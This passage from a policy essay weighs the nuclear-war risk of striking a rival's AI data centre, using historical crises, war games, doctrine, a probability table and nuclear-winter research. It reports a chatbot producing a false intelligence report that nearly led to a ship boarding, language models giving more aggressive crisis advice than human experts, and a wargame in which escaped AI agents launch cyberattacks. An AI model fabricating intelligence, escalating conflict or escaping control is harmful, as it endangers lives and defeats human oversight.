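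Leaders went ahead with all ten of those attacks, presumably because they thought the risk acceptable. Strikes they considered too dangerous never happened, so they aren't in the record. If half of all possible strikes had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use and the other half a 30 percent chance, and leaders could tell them apart and carried out only the safer ones, ten strikes would pass without nuclear use about 82 percent of the time. Laplace's rule would then put the risk at 8 percent, which is about four times the actual risk of a safer strike and just over a quarter of the risk of a more dangerous one.

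The best-known case in the dangerous half is the strike President Kennedy decided against in October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The heads of the American armed forces wanted to bomb them, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

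Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, reported that the president put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy was judging the risk of the blockade, so he would presumably have thought the air strike riskier. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought that the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100. Both men were well informed and attended the same meetings, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than thirty.

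Both men lacked some of the most important facts. Cuba held four times as many Soviet troops as American intelligence believed, and they had brought dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. An air strike would probably have been the first step towards an invasion. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. *Against racing to AGI* uses the phrase to describe a central danger of deterrence by sabotage, which is that some important official may not have heard of the threat.

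American officials were discussing a strike on China's nuclear programme at about the same time. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried to find out in Moscow whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme, or stand aside while America did. Khrushchev was not interested. Planners in Washington kept studying the options through 1964. Robert Johnson, an analyst at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. American intelligence agencies were also unsure that they had found all of China's nuclear plants. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided to let the first test go ahead, and China carried it out a month later.

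China had no nuclear weapons yet, so these officials were worried about an ordinary war with China and perhaps its Soviet ally. They accepted a nuclear-armed rival instead, which turned out to be much easier to live with than many had feared. Less than eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing. Opponents of a strike on a data centre can cite this as a case where preventive war would have been a terrible mistake. Supporters can reply that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China, whereas nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the training is, and the history of the Chinese bomb can't settle that.

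### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, circulated through the military, that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

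Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds, from CNN's account, that an analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

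Other officials checked the original data, found the mistake, and called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, CNN had four sources. Two described armed personnel preparing to board, and others confirmed that American aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the military did not respond to requests for comment. Later accounts, such as Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), all depend on CNN's unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm the story.

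One of CNN's sources said that the report almost started a war. Sam Biddle of The Intercept goes further and argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction. He contrasts it with the vaguer dangers that preoccupy AI companies. That is a good point about priorities, but his estimate of the danger seems much too high. A boarding party would have had to meet resistance, the two governments to start fighting over it, and the fighting to grow into a nuclear war.

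A 1993 confrontation between the United States and China ended without either side firing a shot. American intelligence had wrongly claimed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious. Its navy was far weaker then, and it might react more strongly today.

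The 2026 incident is much better evidence about mistaken strikes than about nuclear war. A single analyst's error put aircraft in the air, even though the raw data that refuted it was available to anyone who checked. A government trying to learn what computation is running inside a foreign building would have nothing so easy to check. Officials did correct the mistake in time, and they would surely examine the evidence for bombing mainland China more carefully than the evidence for boarding a ship. But if China were training in secret, they would have to decide on much weaker evidence than a cargo list.

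### What happens in war games

In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the results of 15 war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the players could use nuclear weapons. CSIS ran them with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after playing an earlier version 24 times without nuclear weapons. Three of the 15 games ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was strongest when the Chinese team's invasion was failing and the players feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. American diplomacy that offered China a way out did more to prevent nuclear use than American nuclear threats did.

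That is 20 percent, the most useful number from any of these games. But it applies to a large war that has already begun, so it can't be the probability for a single strike. The players also knew that nobody would really die, and the designers wanted to learn how nuclear use might come about, which gave them a reason to set up games where it could.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, and her colleagues tested how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect a crisis. In their 2023 study, 580 players in small teams acted as the leaders of a country in conflict with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams learned that their own command systems were vulnerable, and some learned that they could break into the enemy's. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is reassuring about the entanglement route. However,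 some considered delegating or automating launch authority, which makes an accident more likely. Teams that could break into the enemy's systems became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces, so the greater danger may come from the country that strikes.

Another Hoover study had 214 national security experts work in teams to handle a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of AI language models in the same roles. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were more sensitive to small changes in the scenario. A government that asks such models for advice in a crisis may get a more warlike recommendation than its own experts would give.

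Games about an AI race are less informative about nuclear weapons, but they show players choosing to attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers reported that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and said they had grown more concerned about this over time. In one exercise run by Predd and colleagues at RAND, participants acted as a committee of senior American officials dealing with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. Above all, they needed to know who or what was responsible. A government that cannot tell whether a rogue AI or a foreign army attacked it may retaliate against the wrong party.

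### Doctrine and forecasts

China promised on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. If it keeps that promise, any military response to a conventional strike on a data centre would be conventional. For decades its forces were consistent with this promise. Its arsenal was small and poorly suited to a first strike, and by most accounts it stored its warheads apart from its missiles.

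Scholars have several doubts about whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large dams or major cities. It may have meant only threats, not use. Data centres aren't on the list, but a government that had staked its future on AI might see them the same way. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued in 2017 that an American conventional campaign could unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear force, and that Chinese leaders might then consider limited nuclear use. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists doubt a nuclear war could stay limited and are confident that both sides will avoid one. That confidence could make them less careful in a conventional war.

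The US Department of Defense also estimates that China has more than 600 warheads and will have over 1,000 by 2030. It believes that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. China's no-first-use promise would allow this if its leaders believed that nuclear missiles were already on the way, even if they were wrong, so the change matters most because China might misread a strike.

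Other countries have made no such promise. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept the option of using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure. In November 2024, Russia lowered its stated threshold to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. The doctrine that would apply to a strike on a data centre in Virginia or Siberia is therefore vaguer and more threatening than the one that would apply in China. But such doctrines are partly meant to frighten, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine crossed several of its declared lines.

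Judging how much risk a strike would add requires an estimate of the risk without one. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 experts on nuclear risk and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, or roughly 0.25 percent a year. The median superforecaster gave 1 percent, or roughly 0.05 percent a year. A strike that added 5 percentage points would add as much risk as twenty years of ordinary international politics by the experts' estimate, and a hundred years by the superforecasters'.

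None of these forecasters was asked about AI data centres, but their estimates suggest that the risk of nuclear war over a few months without a strike is so small that almost all the risk after a strike would be due to the strike.

### Would a government risk it?

The most detailed study of the political side of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. It sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI would expect to win. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack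 in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

The newsletter Import AI points out that, in the study, the danger of a preventive attack depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, so anyone who persuades a president that superintelligence is possible also makes an attack more likely. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have spent years trying to persuade governments that superintelligence is possible. They would answer that leaders who understand the danger are also more likely to agree to a ban, which would remove most of the reasons to attack.

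Rendall and colleagues also think that a war over a rival's AI programme is hard to imagine, for several reasons. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Attacks on data centres might not work. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and training a model looks harmless from outside. But they add that governments might still risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They point out that the United States took such a risk during the Cuban missile crisis.

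Their argument, like most of Burdette and Demelash's, concerns whether governments would strike. The comparison depends on the chance of nuclear war once a government has struck, which could be high even if strikes are unlikely. If leaders rarely attack nuclear-armed states because they expect terrible consequences, their restraint is a reason to think that the attacks they avoid are dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states in an AI race put survival first and that superintelligence brings decisive military power. On the same assumptions, a country that had just lost its leading data centre would believe that an enemy had tried to take away its means of survival, and it might fight much harder than if it had lost a factory. Leaders who thought of AI as just another industry would have much less reason to risk their own destruction over it. The beliefs that would make a government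 defy a ban and start a dangerous run would therefore also make it fight for the run.

An unchecked race could also cause a war. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing and deterrence by sabotage both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and that nobody can yet determine which raises it more. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the risk of miscalculation is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead. A strike meant to slow AI would lengthen that period. Supporters of a ban would reply that inspections could remove much of the ambiguity, but the country that had just lost a data centre would be the hardest to inspect.

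### A defensible range

One way to combine this evidence is to break the gradual route into steps and multiply their probabilities. The table does this for one conventional strike on a data centre in the homeland of a major nuclear power, with no war already under way. Nuclear war here means a large exchange, which is less likely than the use of a single weapon. The probabilities are judgements, and the low and high columns are meant to be estimates an informed person could make.

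| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country retaliates with military force | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| The fighting grows into a major war | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The major war becomes a nuclear war | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Result of the three steps | 0.5% | 4% | 17% |
| Immediate nuclear retaliation, misreading and accidents | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Total | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The 20 percent in the middle column comes from the CSIS games. The 25 percent is less well supported because it rests on the historical record, in which most limited attacks stayed limited but few were between great powers. An estimate below 1 percent would require confidence that the country would accept the loss, and China's reaction to Stokes's report gives little reason for such confidence. An estimate far above 20 percent would be hard to reconcile with how much damage Russia, Pakistan and Israel have suffered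 without using nuclear weapons.

Someone who thinks the middle column is twice as likely to be right as either of the others should use the weighted average, about 8 percent, in an expected-value calculation. The high column raises the average because its total is so much larger. Laplace's rule also gives about 8 percent, but this is a coincidence.

The total depends most on how likely retaliation is to grow into a major war. Raising that probability from 10 to 50 percent, with the other steps unchanged, raises the middle total from 2.6 percent to 9 percent. The probability depends partly on who attacks. A country that defied a ban backed by the United States, China and Britain together could not hope to win a war against them, so it might respond symbolically and stop. If one superpower struck the other while continuing its own training, the victim would not have that reason for restraint.

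The risk also depends on how many people the attack kills and how close it comes to air defences and command systems. A covert cyberattack would probably carry a lower risk than any figure in the table, because the target country could pretend not to have noticed. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither superpower could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons. If stopping the training required hitting that many, the table wouldn't apply, because the attack itself would be a nuclear war.

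Each further strike would add to the total risk of nuclear war, though probably not by the same amount. A country that did not retaliate after the first strike is more likely to hold back after the second, but it may also have used the time between them to prepare a response.

Finally, the strike might come in the middle of another crisis. About a third of the calculation in the middle column reflects doubt that two countries at peace would start a major war at all, and a confrontation over Taiwan could remove much of that doubt before anyone attacked a data centre. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there may well happen at the same time as a crisis over AI. The risk of nuclear war would then be higher with or without the strike, and the risk added by the strike would depend on whether it turned a blockade into a shooting war or came after the shooting had started.

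## How destructive would the nuclear war be?

The worked examples assume that a nuclear war would kill five billion people, a published estimate for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Most of the deaths would come from famine, after smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years. A war over a data centre might involve far fewer weapons, and scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to matter. Plausible death tolls range from a few thousand to most of humanity.

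### Arsenals and immediate deaths

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia own 83 percent of them.

| Country | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| China | 620 | 34 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest need some preparation. Few of China's warheads are deployed, so it could launch only a small part of its arsenal at once, but far more in a crisis that lasted weeks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. China is adding warheads faster than any other country, though SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese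 warheads by 2030 would be about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile.

A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons and killed perhaps 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. American weapons now range from 0.3 to 455 kilotons, and some Russian ones reach 800. A small weapon exploded over a warship might kill a few thousand sailors. A 100-kiloton weapon over a crowded city could kill several hundred thousand people.

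The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, describes four plausible scales of war: a single explosion, a regional war of 150 warheads, a 400-warhead exchange between larger powers, and a 2,000-warhead exchange between the largest.

Estimates of immediate deaths in a war between the United States and Russia vary about tenfold, mainly because they assume different targets. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war that starts in Europe and escalates, with many of the warheads aimed at military sites. In the simulation, about 34 million people died within hours and another 57 million were injured. In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University assumed that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit urban targets in seven countries, including China, and estimated 360 million direct deaths.

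A war between the United States and China would probably be closer to the 400-warhead exchange. In the Rutgers scenarios that use 100-kiloton weapons, each weapon kills about 80,000 to 510,000 people on average. The average is lowest in the largest war, where many weapons fall on smaller places. At those rates, 400 warheads on cities would kill about 30 to 200 million people. Fewer would die if many of the warheads were aimed at missile silos, which are mostly in thinly populated areas. But attacks on silos usually use ground-level explosions, which produce much more radioactive fallout, and these totals exclude deaths from fallout in the following months.

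### From burning cities to famine

In the 1980s, scientists called the cooling that smoke from a large nuclear war might cause "nuclear winter". The theory is a chain of steps, all of which must hold for a famine to follow.

The flash of a nuclear explosion can set fire to things kilometres away. The blast wave then puts out some of the flames, but it also starts new fires and leaves rubble that can smoulder and flare up later. If a district holds enough fuel and the weather is favourable, the fires merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single strong column and pulls in wind from every side.

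The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight, and the effect on the climate depends mainly on how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, there is no rain, so the soot can stay for years. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) found that sunlight would heat the soot and the warmed air would carry it higher. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) calculated that 37 percent of the soot would remain after 8.7 years. Earlier studies had estimated that it would fall to that level in four to six and a half years.

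Wildfires have shown that soot can lift itself in this way. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further in the sunlight and travelled round the world for months. But the smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war the Rutgers team modelled would send up 5 million tonnes.

Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight, so the land cools and less rain falls. Mills and colleagues calculated that the soot would also destroy 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas, letting in more ultraviolet light, which harms people and crops.

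The Rutgers team put six amounts of soot into a climate model and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C, and the world's main crops yielded 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. Even that drop would be larger than any since United Nations records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C, and crop calories fell by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

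To estimate deaths from lost crops, the team assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, countries stop trading food, and half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on about 1,900 calories a day from its own harvest, and assumed that everyone else would get no food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
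|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war that begins between the United States and Russia. A war between the United States and China in which 500 weapons hit cities might resemble the fifth row, with a famine half as deadly as the largest in the table, though Chinese and American cities would burn differently from Indian ones.

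Several of the team's assumptions may make its famine estimates too high. Halting trade causes much of the hunger in the smaller wars. The team calculates that about 5 percent of the world's people, some 350 million, would go without food if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and gave all animal feed to people, everyone could survive on what grew after 47 million tonnes of soot. Sharing would not be enough after 150 million tonnes, because an equal ration would be about 1,100 calories a day, less than a resting body uses.

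The team also left out changes that farmers and governments might make, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses, and growing seaweed or edible microbes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, but its researchers are unsure how much industry and trade would survive to produce them. The team also ignored shortages of fuel and fertiliser, fallout, and the extra ultraviolet light, which could make the famine worse than it estimated.

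The largest scenario also assumes an unusually destructive war. It puts 4,400 warheads on cities, but the United States and Russia together have only about 3,570 deployed. The National Academies think it more likely that countries would use about half of their arsenals. The fifth row similarly assumes 500 warheads, but India and Pakistan have only about 360 between them.

The study's worst case kills about 80 percent of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries it covers in 2010. The same share of today's eight billion would be 6.4 billion, so five billion deaths today would mean that people had managed to make the famine a little less severe.

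### The dispute over the soot

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that other researchers had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and the effects on global temperature were small and faded within five years.

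Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed at 9 to 13 kilometres, and got cooling similar to the earlier studies. The two groups therefore broadly agree on what soot does once it is high up, but disagree on whether city fires would lift it that high. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to differences in the soot each group puts into its climate model and in the kind of fire each expects.

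Alan Robock and his colleagues objected in a published reply that the Los Alamos team had based its city on a suburb of Atlanta with too little to burn, and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes, when most of the fuel was still unburnt. In 2019 Reisner's group answered that adding far more fuel did not change the conclusion, because a very dense fire runs short of oxygen.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, from 2020, simulated the same war using different models for the fire plumes and the global atmosphere. According to ZME Science, it found that temperatures would fall by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, and hardly at all if only suburbs did. The researchers worked at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, as Los Alamos does, so their result is hard to dismiss as campaigning. It also suggests that Los Alamos and Rutgers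 may both be right about the fires they chose to model.

Humidity matters as well as fuel. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, found that a firestorm's plume can reach the stratosphere only with the heat released by condensing moisture. The same attack could therefore have very different effects in a humid summer and a dry winter.

The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided saying which group was right. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and in how people and economies react. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

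Some people suspect that scientists' interests, as well as physics, explain the disagreement. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. A country's threat to strike first is less believable if a successful strike would also starve its own people, and Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping that threat believable. University scientists who want disarmament have an interest in the opposite result. Neither motive shows whose plume model is better, and the Livermore study shows that scientists sometimes depart from their group's usual view. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

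Los Alamos's result offers little reassurance about a much larger war. It concerns 100 small weapons, while the largest Rutgers scenario has 44 times as many, each nearly seven times as powerful, and larger fires are more likely to send smoke high. However, when the two groups' results are adjusted to the same basis, Los Alamos finds that almost seventy times less soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton. If Los Alamos is right and the ratio holds for big wars, the 150 million tonnes of soot in the largest Rutgers scenario would shrink to about 2 million, and cooling would not cause a global famine. If the Rutgers figure is only three times too high, 50 million tonnes would remain, enough to leave about 2.5 billion people without food.

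### Could a nuclear war end humanity?

Toby Ord puts the chance that a nuclear war will happen in the next hundred years and permanently destroy humanity's prospects at 1 in 1,000. The chance that a war would do so once it had begun is higher, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament allows a rough estimate of it. Dividing the median forecasts for extinction from nuclear war by those for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity gives about 2 percent for the superforecasters and 7 percent for the specialists. Both are probably too high, since people find it hard to give tiny probabilities.

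The main reason to expect humanity to survive is that many people would remain alive in many places. Even the worst Rutgers scenario leaves well over a billion people with food. Much of the southern hemisphere would see no explosions, and the oceans would moderate the cold there. In the model, Australia's wheat harvest holds up or even grows, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out, including those with farmland, ports and working governments. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also considers it unlikely that nuclear war would directly cause extinction. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on simulations of a war between the United States and Russia, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction.

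Some estimates are much lower still. An analyst who works on emergency food supplies put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 2 billion a year by multiplying a 1.3 percent yearly chance of a nuclear attack, a 4 percent chance that it would leave the world short of food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage would cause extinction. But the one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. Using it here wrongly assumes that people in the worst famine in history would be no more likely to die out than a mammal species in an ordinary year.

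The estimates could also be too low because survivors would face several dangers at once. Australia's harvest depends on imported fuel and fertiliser as well as the weather, and the country might have to feed millions of refugees or use its navy to turn them away. The National Academies warn that many of the models were built for present-day conditions, and that predictions for the oceans depend on a single model of the Earth. They also raise the possibility that spreading ice would reflect more sunlight and keep the planet cold long after the soot had gone. Survivors might fight each other, perhaps with biological weapons. None of these dangers looks likely to kill everyone, but nobody has worked out their combined effect.

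A fair range for the chance that a full-scale nuclear war ends humanity is between 1 in 10,000 and a few percent. A chance near the top of that range would matter a good deal to the comparison. If it were 2 percent, a strike that raised the risk of war by 5 percentage points would add 0.1 points of extinction risk through nuclear war alone. That is a sixth of the 0.6-point reduction in AI risk assumed in the earlier example.

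### Recovery, government and AI

The worst outcome short of extinction is that civilisation collapses and never recovers, so that humanity survives but loses much of what it could have achieved. People who expect recovery point out that survivors would have books, tools, scrap metal and farmland, none of which the first farmers had, and that agriculture arose independently in several parts of the world. Doubters reply that the easily reached coal and oil are mostly gone, so a second industrial revolution would be harder to start. Even a full-scale war would probably leave some industrial countries standing, particularly in the Southern Hemisphere, and they wouldn't have to start again.

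Recovery might bring worse governments. The National Academies list curtailed civil liberties, mass displacement and hoarding among the likely social effects. A government that rations food has to decide who eats, and may keep that power after the shortage ends. The war would probably destroy many of the strongest democracies, along with some of the strongest dictatorships. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that, over the very long run, the most important effect of a nuclear war may be its influence on the values of the civilisation that recovers. Authoritarian states have sometimes become free again after a few decades, so authoritarian rule after the war needn't be permanent, unless such a government was the first to build powerful AI.

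Whether a nuclear war would delay or hasten dangerous AI depends largely on its size. The companies that make the most advanced chips, and the machines that produce them, are concentrated in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A full exchange would probably destroy or isolate most of them, and the survivors would spend years securing food, fuel and medicine before they rebuilt anything so complicated. A war that ended after a few dozen explosions might leave most of the industry intact and make every surviving government much more frightened of its rivals. A small war is therefore more likely than a large one to lead straight to the kind of reckless race that raised the AI risk to 40 percent in the earlier example.

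Even a full exchange would not return the world to a time before AI. Saved copies of many existing models and their training methods would survive, as would millions of chips outside the warring countries. Survivors could resume AI development much closer to the danger threshold than today's developers started. They would have fewer safety researchers and possibly no institution able to enforce a ban. But people who had lived through a war over AI might insist on a ban, as many countries that had suffered two world wars accepted limits on their own power after 1945. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction would prevail, so a nuclear war could raise or lower AI risk, and it seems unwise to count it as progress on AI safety.

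### Three cases

The three cases below cover most of this range. Each death toll includes deaths in the few years after the war and assumes a world population of eight billion.

| Case | What happens | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use | Up to a few hundred warheads, and the fighting stops before a full exchange | About 100 million |
| Large exchange, mild climate effects | About 2,000 warheads, but little soot reaches the stratosphere | About 500 million |
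| Large exchange, severe famine | Thousands of warheads, and soot dims the sun for years | About 5 billion |

The figure of 100 million deaths is close to the direct toll of the 250-weapon war in the third row of the Rutgers table, and it falls within the range for 400 warheads on Chinese and American cities. It is high for limited use, because a war that ended after one or two weapons would kill far fewer people. It holds only if little soot reaches the stratosphere. If the Rutgers team is right about the soot, a few hundred weapons used on cities would also cause a famine that killed a billion people or more.

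The estimate of 500 million deaths combines direct and indirect deaths, both of which are uncertain. Between 150 and 360 million people might die directly, depending on how many of the warheads hit cities. Others would die of fallout, untreated injuries and disease, or from the collapse of trade, which alone could leave about 350 million people without food. Five hundred million is near the middle of the possible totals.

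The difference between the second and third cases depends mostly on how high the soot rises, which researchers at Los Alamos and Rutgers dispute. If severe famine has only a 20 percent chance of following a large exchange, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 5 billion + 0.8 × 0.5 billion = 1.4 billion, nearly three times the toll of the milder case.

The earlier estimate that a strike adds 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war counted only large exchanges. The risk of limited use is additional and probably larger, since most large exchanges would follow the use of a few weapons, and some wars would stop there.

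## How much worse is extinction than billions of deaths?

The loss ratio of 1.6 in the earlier examples counts only deaths among people alive today and assumes a nuclear war that kills five billion. Extinction would kill eight billion, so by this measure it is 16 times as bad as a war that kills 500 million and 80 times as bad as one that kills 100 million. For a large exchange with a 20 percent chance of severe famine, the ratio is 5.7.

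Counting more than deaths lowers these figures a little. Survivors of a nuclear war would go hungry and lose their families, so the war would do more harm than its death toll shows. Some AI catastrophes would leave people alive but permanently powerless. If half of them did, and a powerless life were half as good as an ordinary one, an AI catastrophe would on average be as bad as six billion deaths, and the ratio for the worst war would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Counting people who haven't been born changes the ratio far more.

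### Counting future people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the surviving 1 percent could be the ancestors of almost everyone who will ever live.

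Parfit was right about what most people think, at least at first. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2019 survey in which only 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is now. Many people who reject Parfit's conclusion may therefore not have been thinking about the future.

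The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. He proposed maximising the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, but allowed exceptions because other things matter too. His argument became one of the foundations of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things we can do.

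Dividing Bostrom's 10 million billion lives by five billion war deaths gives a loss ratio of two million. But that would be right only if a nuclear war did no harm to later generations. If there is some chance that the war ends humanity, or leaves it permanently worse off, then the war also costs part of the future:

loss ratio = (people alive now + future lives) ÷ (war deaths + lasting damage × future lives)

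Lasting damage is the share of the future's value that the war would destroy on average. A war with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity does lasting damage of 0.1 percent, and so does a war with a 1 in 500 chance of halving the future's value. The table gives the loss ratio for a war that kills five billion people.

| Future lives | Lasting damage 0.1% | Lasting damage 2% | Lasting damage 5% |
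|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 billion | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 168 | 40 | 18 |
| 10 million billion | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

With a large enough future population, the people alive now hardly affect the result, and the ratio settles at 1 divided by the lasting damage. The ratio is then 1,000 if the damage is 0.1 percent and 20 if it is 5 percent. Adding more future people beyond that point makes no difference, so whether humanity will settle other galaxies barely affects this decision. An increase in lasting damage from 0.1 to 5 percent, however, divides the ratio by fifty.

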